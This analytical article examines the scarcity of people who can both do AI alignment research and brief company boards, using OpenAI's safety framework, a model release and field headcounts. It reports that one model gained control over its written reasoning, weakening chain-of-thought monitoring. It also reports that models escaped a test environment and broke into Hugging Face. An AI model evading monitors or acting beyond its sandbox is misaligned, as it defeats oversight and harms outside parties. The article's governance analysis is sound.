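# Why few senior people can both do AI alignment research and work with company boards

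## What a safety leader does between researchers and a board

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Much of it happens at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers' findings bear on decisions such as whether to release a model, but executives make those decisions, and a board of directors oversees the executives. Directors mostly come from business, law or public service, and few of them could check an alignment result.

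Someone has to explain researchers' findings to the board. That person usually holds a senior safety post, an executive job with responsibility for safety decisions across a company, such as head of preparedness or head of safety systems. A dual-skilled candidate for such a post has a research record that machine-learning researchers respect and has advised or sat on a board or similar governing body. This excludes a professor who has never briefed a director and a former general counsel who cannot tell a sound evaluation from a weak one. Employers and funders say dual-skilled candidates are scarce.

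### Boards, committees and safety frameworks

A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees accounts and risk, but it does not run the company. Most directors serve part time and learn about the business from papers and presentations that management prepares, so what they can decide depends heavily on what information reaches them and in what form.

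Some boards delegate safety oversight to a safety committee of directors, which sometimes has the power to delay a model's release. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's for-profit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee require safety measures up to and including a halt to a release. The group adds that OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security", which leaves the limits of that power unclear.

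A safety framework is a company's written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while still developing it.

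### One release, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, and the public record of its release is unusually full.

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders.

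This stage is research, and it goes wrong in ways that only researchers are likely to notice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), discounts this result because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used it. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

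The next step is to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. One way a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is by being able to develop, without human help, attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, without hints. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the usual protections; the official version took another 12 hours. It also broke the kernel. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. No single score could settle whether Astra met the definition, so somebody had to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in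 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

Whether Astra scored above the threshold on one biological test depended on how refusals were counted. The test had 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on what the model knows, which gives a score of 90%. For three newer tests of Critical biological capability, the company drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to choose its thresholds, and called the choice "difficult".

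If a model has crossed a threshold, the advisory group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report explains how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, what risk remains, and the limits of the evidence. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose an alternative. Judging whether a safeguard works takes technical expertise, but the remaining risk also has to be explained plainly, because a non-specialist will have to act on it.

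The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. The group's recommendation is therefore advice, and its influence depends a good deal on how well someone explains it.

The board comes last. Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but a release does not have to wait for a vote. Practice seems to be stricter. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its requests for data before "final review" had held up a model. The same critics say that every member is a part-time director and that they know of no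 staff who work for the committee. If that is right, the directors' understanding depends on the people whose decisions they are reviewing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the system card into seven points. Most are reassuring, but the fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When the UK AI Security Institute told the model to keep its reasoning within a set constraint, it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. A safety leader has to turn that figure into a choice the board can vote on. They might tell directors that one of the company's main monitoring methods is weaker than it was, that the model has evaded it mostly in tests where it was told to try, and that the company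 can release now, restrict access or wait.

Whoever writes that sentence has to know how thoroughly anyone looked. For instance, the UK institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it does so. Answering a director's good follow-up question requires knowing the research, which is the best argument for having one person who can do both jobs. The argument is not conclusive, because a committee may have its own expert, as OpenAI's does (its chair is a machine-learning professor), or an executive may bring a researcher to the meeting.

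A plain explanation can also be very short. In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

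Safety decisions also arise outside model releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain report that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not public whether anyone told the board committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alarms now go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Boards don't work that fast, but directors can approve such a rule beforehand and hear about its use afterwards. Part of a safety leader's job is therefore to recognise which technical incidents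 ought to go to the board.

### What OpenAI advertised for

In late December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was looking for a head of preparedness, at a salary that Fortune (2025) put at $555,000 plus equity. The advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, lists six duties, seven requirements and one optional extra. The classifications in the right-hand column below are judgements, and some are debatable.

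| What the advertisement asks for | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Duty: own the preparedness strategy from end to end, covering evaluations, threat models and mitigations | Technical and managerial |
| Duty: lead development of evaluations that are precise, robust and able to keep pace with product cycles | Technical |
| Duty: oversee the design of safeguards in major risk areas such as cyber and biology | Technical |
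| Duty: guide the interpretation of results and make sure they inform launch decisions, policy choices and safety cases | Technical, with explanation |
| Duty: revise the framework as risks, capabilities or outside expectations change | Technical and policy |
| Duty: work with research, engineering, product, policy enforcement, governance and external partners | Managerial |
| Requirement: motivation to make frontier AI safe | Personal |
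| Requirement: deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a neighbouring field | Technical |
| Requirement: experience of designing or running rigorous evaluations of complex systems | Technical |
| Requirement: comfort with high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty | Technical |
| Requirement: crisp communication, and skill at aligning different stakeholders around safety decisions | Explanation |
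| Requirement: experience of leading technical teams or cross-functional projects in research-heavy settings | Managerial |
| Requirement: a balance of scientific depth with tight operational deadlines | Managerial |
| Optional: experience in threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity, misalignment or similar | Technical |

OpenAI's job listing does not mention the board of directors. The word "governance" appears once, in the list of groups to work with, and the closest thing to board work is the line about stakeholders. OpenAI also did not specifically require a research record, since a career in security could satisfy the requirement for expertise. Someone could therefore meet every requirement without being able to do both alignment research and board work.

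The job may still have involved contact with directors. Advertisements don't list every duty, and the post was in the Safety Systems department, so its holder would presumably have reached the board through that department's head and the chief executive. But the role was further from the board than before. When OpenAI (2024) set up the Safety and Security Committee, the then head of preparedness sat on it beside the directors. The company later made it an independent committee of the board. According to OpenAI's announcement, "company leadership" briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, which may or may not include the person who knows those evaluations best.

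### Legal duties

Governments have begun to turn parts of this from company policy into legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for a written account of how a developer manages its most serious risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both. This document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the framework OpenAI set for itself, and the risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

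OpenAI assigns the responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors "exercise systemic risk oversight", is responsible in Europe. OpenAI does not assign the risk to any manager by job title. The heads of preparedness and safety systems, the general counsel and several others may propose changes to the document, but the legal department manages the revision, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

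So a second group of directors now needs to understand what a model can do. OpenAI also now commits to recording, for every model it releases under the document, why it finds the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions are hard to write down without research judgement, and the text is of little use if directors cannot follow it. A company can still have one person supply the research judgement and another explain it to directors.

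SB 53 puts limited legal pressure on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the company faces penalties under the law if it breaks its governance document, but calls that document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer document omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. The law may eventually cover earlier stages of development, since OpenAI itself has called for amending SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training.

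### Four explanations of the shortage

If a company can't find someone to do both alignment research and board work, too few people may have both skills, the company may be screening out good candidates, or the job may be unattractive. The vacancy is about equally consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

Perhaps too few people have both skills. Counting fewer such candidates than posts would support this explanation, while finding many of them working elsewhere would undermine it.

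Perhaps hiring filters out people with both skills because employers don't screen for the whole job. It would be good evidence for this if companies had rejected such applicants. A job advertisement that doesn't mention the board, like OpenAI's, is weaker evidence, because recruiters may still ask about board experience in interviews. The explanation is wrong if employers already interview people with both skills and make them offers.

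The job may instead lead people who can do both to turn it down or leave. Altman told prospective applicants, "This will be a stressful job." Declined offers and short stays would support this explanation, especially if those who left blamed pressure or a lack of authority. It would be less likely if safety leaders stayed as long as other executives.

The shortage may instead come from how companies define the job, which perhaps should not fall to one person. OpenAI has moved toward dividing the work. In August 2026 it said that separate leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, while denying a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the preparedness team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives two readings of the change, that it puts the analysis next to the engineering and that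 it leaves no single team with the whole picture. This explanation would be more plausible if companies that divide the work still get clear, timely findings to their directors, and less plausible if warnings get lost between the specialists and the board.

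## How many people could do the job

Nobody keeps a list of people who can both do alignment research and work with boards, so any estimate has to start from the size of the AI safety field, which several people have tried to count.

### Counts of the field

At the start of 2023, about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This estimate comes from *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It counts full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

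Hilton averaged three estimates of the number of technical researchers. The first used staff numbers in AI Watch, a database of organisations, and gave 196. The second adapted earlier work by the researcher Gavin Leech, included an estimate of how much academic computer science was relevant, and gave 580. The third adjusted a 2022 tally by Stephen McAleese and gave 267. Hilton's 90% confidence interval for the total ran from 200 to 1,000. He estimated that there were about 800 support staff as well, but that figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 2,357.

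*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety by September 2025, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. This method produced both overcounts and undercounts. His first version counted Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. It also gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 people, when someone who works there put the number at about 18. The larger omission is probably researchers at universities and in China who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the label.

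Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years, about 40% a year, comes from better counting. McAleese's growth curve for technical staff rises by about 21% a year. For other staff, he found that a straight line fits 2010 to 2025 well, although growth sped up around 2023. A rise from 100 to 500 since 2022 is hard to reconcile with that line, so his earlier count probably missed many of these people.

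His figures for the frontier companies look especially low. He counted 105 people: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and none at xAI. Six months later Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, identified 373 full-time safety staff at the same four companies, out of more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026) had asked the firm to investigate for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* after the companies declined to give her numbers.

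Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It interpreted safety broadly, counting temporary fellows, people who report software flaws for a reward, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the result too low, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's column. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. None of the three gave its own figure, so outsiders cannot check the objection. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total to just under 1,400.

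The total depends more on what counts as safety work than on any of these corrections. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that over 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. Most AI companies do this as part of finishing a product. Including all those engineers would nearly double McAleese's technical count, but many of them would not describe their job as safety.

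Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimated that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. She went above McAleese's count of 1,100 because it included only organisations that call their work AI safety. The higher figure is a judgement and has no published tally behind it. At that size, the whole field would still be about as large as one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees according to 80,000 Hours.

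The calculations below use 1,500, which is McAleese's total with the Glass.ai correction, rounded up to allow for some growth since. This figure is too low if Qureshi is right.

### How many are senior

None of these counts separates senior people from junior ones. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They considered a senior researcher to be roughly someone who can set a research agenda, work without supervision and mentor others. Nobody can judge those abilities from a staff page, and MATS did not try to quantify them. The description also doesn't cover working with boards, so a researcher could fit it without ever having explained a result to a non-specialist.

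Data from Roytburg and Miller (2025) give a rough idea of how many people publish repeatedly on safety. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is about how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They took papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out those about safety or ethics. Of the 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, 1,233 (13%) had written more than one of the papers.

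Two papers in about five years is a low bar that plenty of doctoral students clear. But the researchers left out preprints, where much alignment work first appears. They also put anyone whose papers touched on both safety and ethics in a separate group, which has another 2,328 authors with at least two papers. The number of senior researchers could therefore be higher or lower than 1,233.

If 10% of the field's 1,500 people were senior, that would be 150 people. Nearly half the field does non-technical work, where few people have a research record, so almost one in five technical staff would have to be senior, which is probably generous. Arb Research's lists of "some names" in safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic total 69 people, by no means all of them senior. The senior share may also be falling, because training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, many of them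 near the start of their careers.

### From the field to a pool of candidates

A simple way to estimate the pool is to start with everyone in the field and keep only those who meet each condition:

**pool = people in the field × share with a senior research record × share of those with board-level experience × share of those willing and free of conflicts**

If 10% of 1,500 people have a senior research record, that leaves 150. If 10% of those also have board-level experience, 15 remain, and if 30% of the 15 are willing and free of conflicts, the pool is 4 or 5 people. These percentages are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and no survey has measured any of them.

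Whether someone meets the last condition depends on the post. A researcher who works for one AI company, or owns its shares, can hardly be an independent director of a rival. If Glass.ai is right, about a quarter of the field works at four companies. The same researcher could resign, perhaps sell the shares, and take an executive job at the rival. So 30% might be too high for board seats and too low for executive posts.

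Board-level experience is harder to deal with. The formula needs the share of *senior researchers* who have it. Lacking that, it is natural to use the share of everyone in the field who has it, but this gives the right answer only if the two kinds of experience are unrelated, so that a senior researcher is no more or less likely than anyone else to have dealt with a board. A correlation factor, k, corrects for this:

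**k = share of senior researchers with board-level experience ÷ share of the whole field with board-level experience**

The pool is then the original product multiplied by k. k is 1 if the two kinds of experience are unrelated, above 1 if people with one are more likely to have the other, and below 1 if they are less likely to.

There are good reasons to expect the two kinds of experience to go together. Someone who founds a research organisation usually reports to its board and may sit on it, and a board that wants a technical director will probably approach a well-known researcher. Age also has a large effect. If half the field is too young to have either kind of experience, the 150 senior researchers and the 150 people with board-level experience must all come from the older 750, so each group is 20% of that half. Even if the two are unrelated among older people, 20% of 20% of 750 is 30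 people with both, twice the 15 expected from the general rates. In this example, age alone makes k equal to 2.

The value of k could be below 1 because both kinds of experience take years to get. A researcher who spends a decade in meetings publishes less, and much of the field's board experience may belong to lawyers, managers and policy specialists. This could cancel some of the effect of age, but it would have to be strong to cancel all of it in a field with so many newcomers.

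With k = 3, the illustrative pool grows from 4 or 5 people to 13 or 14. With both shares at 10%, this corresponds to a correlation coefficient of only about 0.22. Because both kinds of experience are rare, even a weak correlation greatly increases the number of people who have both. The largest possible k in this example is 10, when every senior researcher has board-level experience, and it gives a pool of 45.

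Doubling any input doubles the pool, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the first example, with k = 1. The ranges are also judgements.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting pool |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,100 to 3,000 | 3.3 to 9 |
| Share with a senior research record | 3% to 15% | 1.4 to 6.8 |
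| Share with board-level experience | 2% to 20% | 0.9 to 9 |
| Correlation factor k | 0.5 to 5 | 2.3 to 22.5 |
| Share willing and free of conflicts | 10% to 50% | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The size of the field affects the estimate least, although people have worked hardest to count it. Board-level experience and k each change the estimate tenfold. Multiplying them gives the share of senior researchers who have dealt with a board, so they amount to one unknown. Listing about 150 senior researchers and checking their careers would measure that share directly and improve the estimate more than another count of the whole field.

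The share of senior alignment researchers with board experience depends on what counts as experience. Many of the 115 or so organisations on McAleese's original lists are small nonprofits, and serving on one of their boards may have involved little more than approving a budget. The share might be near 20% if all such seats count, but near 2% if only people who have taken a contested technical question to directors are included.

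The estimated pool ranges from effectively zero, if every input is at the bottom of its range, to 225 people, if every input is at the top. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for producing a reliable estimate.

### The posts that want them

The number of posts is also uncertain, partly because companies keep reorganising them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that the company combined safety and research under a new vice-president. OpenAI alone had between one and six senior safety posts that summer, depending on which titles count as senior (its three risk leads, for example) and whether it still had a separate head of preparedness.

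If only posts with company-wide responsibility count, OpenAI has at least two: the vice-president and the head of safety systems. The chair of its board safety committee makes three. The heads of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office bring the total to seven, before counting any other company or country. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta each have one senior safety executive and one board seat that requires technical expertise, the total is 15. Those last eight posts are an assumption, and a full count could well be higher.

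Some of the 15 may not need someone with both skills. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness without requiring a research record or board experience, and the head of a government institute answers to ministers or senior officials more than to directors. A four-member board committee may also need only one member who can question the research.

It is fairer to compare the 4 or 5 available candidates with the posts that fall vacant, and everyone who has both skills with all 15 posts. Comparing only the available candidates with all 15 would misleadingly suggest a severe shortage, because most of the posts are already filled, and some of the people in them may have both skills but have been excluded by the formula as unavailable.

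In the example, 15 people have both skills if k is 1, and 45 if k is 3. There are 15 posts, so filling them all would take everyone with both skills if k is 1, but only a third of them if k is 3. If people stay three years on average, five posts open each year. The available pool would be 4 or 5 people at k = 1, which would not last a year, but at k = 3 it would last nearly three years even if nobody new qualified. A real shortage is therefore plausible, but the case for it depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

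Companies can fill a vacancy by hiring from each other, but this doesn't increase the number of people who can do the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. Her new manager there, Jan Leike, was head of safety research at OpenAI until May 2024.

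### People outside the field

The formula starts with people who already work on AI safety, but an employer can look elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from their 12 conferences, and fewer than 3% were purely about safety. Most people with a strong machine-learning record are therefore outside the field, and some of them have founded companies, run large laboratories or served as directors. They would already have other researchers' respect but would have to learn the safety research. That would take real effort, though perhaps less than teaching an alignment researcher how boards work.

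Including even a few senior machine-learning researchers from outside the alignment field would change the result. Suppose there are 5,000 of these researchers, 10% have board-level experience, and 3% of those would be willing and free of conflicts of interest, a tenth of the rate assumed for people in the field. That gives 15 candidates, more than three times the original pool. These numbers are also invented, but they don't need to be very accurate for outsiders to outnumber insiders.

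Security chiefs are another possible source of candidates. Those who have briefed directors after a serious breach have done something close to the board half of the job. But a headcount can't show whether alignment researchers would trust them to judge alignment work.

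## What employers and job seekers report

A headcount can't show whether an employer would hire someone, or why not. Several organisations have asked employers directly, and in 2026 a few people also began interviewing applicants. Almost all of this evidence is about AI safety jobs in general. None of the interviewers specifically looked for people who can both do alignment research and work with a board, so their findings are only indirect evidence about that shortage.

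### Three types of researcher

MATS gives the most detailed account of what employers want. Its 23 interviews in late 2025 updated a larger set from early 2024. For the earlier study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each, all on condition of anonymity. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. Their answers were merged into a "distilled consensus", so readers can't tell how many of the 31 held a given view.

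The study describes three types of researcher. Connectors link theory to experiment and choose what to work on based on original ideas about how AI systems behave. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, often within an agenda someone else has set. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects and communicating the work. The study's examples are well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as Connectors and Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda as Iterators. It names no Amplifiers, though MATS counts most of its staff as that type.

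In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the frontier companies had a backlog of experiments and needed experienced people to clear it. Organisations with fewer than ten staff usually existed to pursue one Connector's idea and had little use for a second Connector. Amplifiers were the top hiring priority only at organisations of 10 to 30 people, where the need for managers became strong as headcount approached 20.

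A dual-skilled candidate would have to be a Connector or seasoned Iterator who also has an Amplifier's skills. Such people may well exist, since yams and colleagues found that abilities tend to converge with experience and that senior researchers are often hard to classify. But several interviewees at growing organisations had looked for an Amplifier with strong research vision, and thought that people with better vision and taste tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. They decided to hire for the collaborative skills and rely on their existing leaders for vision.

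This is the closest thing in the interviews to evidence on k, the correlation factor in the estimate of the candidate pool. If good researchers are worse than average at compromise, fewer of them will have done well with boards, and k will be lower. But the impression could also come from how employers hire. An employer who hires people good at either research or compromise, and rejects those good at neither, will have many staff with only one of these strengths, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. Compromising with colleagues also differs from explaining a risk to directors, which sometimes requires refusing to compromise.

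The 2024 interviews also suggested that some types are easier to hire from other fields. Employers often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little AI safety experience. An Iterator from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training, and hiring a Connector from outside was nearly impossible, because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time. If so, it should be easier to find an outsider who can manage and explain than one who can judge the research.

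### How demand changed by late 2025

John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23 of the later interviews for MATS. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Fewer of his interviewees worked in governance than in technical research.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record of important ideas | Still below demand for Iterators, but most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
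| Iterator | Highest at frontier companies and small organisations | Still the strongest, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Amplifier | Highest at organisations of 10 to 30 people | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

The Connector row changed mainly in what employers expected, and they may have been wrong. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent trend. When a reader asked whether the earlier findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but thought the three types were still sound and the emphasis was shifting. The two studies also used different samples, which may explain part of the change.

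Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that their processes had "completely changed" in three years because of AI. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones because they could spot and correct bad design in the generated code. Junior engineers often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite the code later. Based on these changes, employers expected that over the next two to five years they would want fewer people for junior technical work and more with strategic judgement, people skills and "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems and set priorities without constant guidance.

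The judgement that a senior safety post needs is also becoming more valuable in the laboratory, so the post is no easier to fill. A company that moves a senior researcher into a job full of briefings and committees now loses more research than it would have a few years ago, particularly if that researcher directs a large amount of AI labour.

### Too few supervisors

The late 2025 interviews also produced an explanation of why senior people are scarce. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, and funding is often available, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision drops. Employers therefore look for recruits who need little supervision and can contribute immediately, most of whom are already senior. Juniors who aren't hired don't get the experience they would need to supervise others, so the shortage continues.

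To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose each supervisor takes on two juniors, and half of all juniors are able to supervise after four years. If nobody leaves, the number of supervisors doubles in four years. That is slightly slower than the growth of the technical workforce, which McAleese estimated at 21% a year, enough to double it in a little over three and a half years. If employers become choosier and each supervisor takes only one junior, the number of supervisors grows by just half in four years. A shortage can therefore develop even while the number of supervisors is growing, if the number of people who need them grows faster.

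Advertised jobs fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and excludes frontier companies and unadvertised jobs. The figures would also look like this if AI tools had reduced the need for juniors, regardless of how many supervisors were available.

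Hiring managers told BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI safety, much the same thing. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that they most wanted people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a strong record from another field if the candidate had thought seriously about why the work matters. BlueDot concludes that lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free course as the first step.

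The supervision account does not apply everywhere. Some larger organisations told MATS that they had room to grow but that internal rules on headcount prevented it. Frontier companies use their own engineers, who already know the code, for many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products. Outsiders can't easily learn this work, because it means improving one aspect of a model's behaviour without making others worse, inside a system that only the company can see.

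Companies may also be able to ease the shortage by splitting supervision between someone who judges the science and someone who manages the people, just as they might split a senior safety post. A research manager supervises and organises researchers' work without necessarily leading the research. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are scarce partly because people drawn to AI safety tend to want to do research themselves, but project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers.

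These three publications all involve MATS, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings. The 80,000 Hours article relays the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who co-wrote the 2024 study and gave guidance and editorial support on the 2025 one. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion. In its 2025 write-up, it says fellowships are valuable because they let employers watch candidates over an extended period, and it invites donations to support MATS, which runs a fellowship. The account is still plausible, and other employers have supported it.

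### Governance jobs

The governance interviews are more relevant to the board-facing half of the job. Employers told MATS that the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People learn much of this by working in government rather than by reading about it.

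Governance work is largely explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. The candidates who succeeded could also build relationships with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. In its reply to the reader, MATS described demand for people who have technical knowledge and organisational judgement and can explain ideas to non-technical audiences. This nearly describes someone who could do both alignment research and board work, except that the audience is in government. Success with officials is encouraging but inconclusive evidence that someone could brief a board, because a director has duties to one company and votes on what it does.

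The evidence on governance is also thin. Before the 2025 interviews, the main public study was *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), which drew on conversations with a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and with two more people about technical work for governance. Employers do not seem to require long experience. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations, one to three years of policy work was enough to be useful. The same leaders had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who knew about AI, and good chiefs of staff.

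### Is there a shortage of leaders?

"Talent Constraints in AI Safety", a review from spring 2026, brought much of this evidence together. Its author collected every relevant post and document she could find from roughly the past three years, and added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and conversations with others in the field. She found that technical research has plenty of juniors but too few seniors to mentor them, and that senior operations staff are scarce. She found no systematic data that would confirm or refute a shortage of leaders.

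One person, who had been in the field for only four months, guessed that there is a shortage of leaders for AI safety organisations. She had heard of a few organisations that had searched for a leader for a long time. She said a shortage could be hard to see because a researcher may take over out of duty when nobody else will. She also thought that leading an AI safety organisation brings few rewards beyond those of research, unlike in most companies, where people compete for the top jobs. She warned that the published evidence comes disproportionately from a few sources, including MATS.

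The review also reports that employers filling senior operations jobs want someone both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people without that commitment. Grantmakers have the same problem and often choose the junior, reasoning that experience will come with time but commitment may not. Making the same choice for a senior safety post would produce leaders who understand the research community well but have never dealt with a board.

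The evidence that managers are hard to find is somewhat firmer. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which employers had most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. The surveys did not record how many capable people applied or how many the employers turned away, so the difficulty could reflect either a lack of candidates or overly strict hiring standards.

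Job advertisements provide a check on what employers say in interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by the same author as the spring review, covers postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Its sample includes 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations, identified by words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" and "Board" in the job title. The job board had labelled 52.4% of these posts as needing management skills, 35.5% operations and 33.8% policy. Only 8.6%, or about 30 posts, were labelled as needing research skills.

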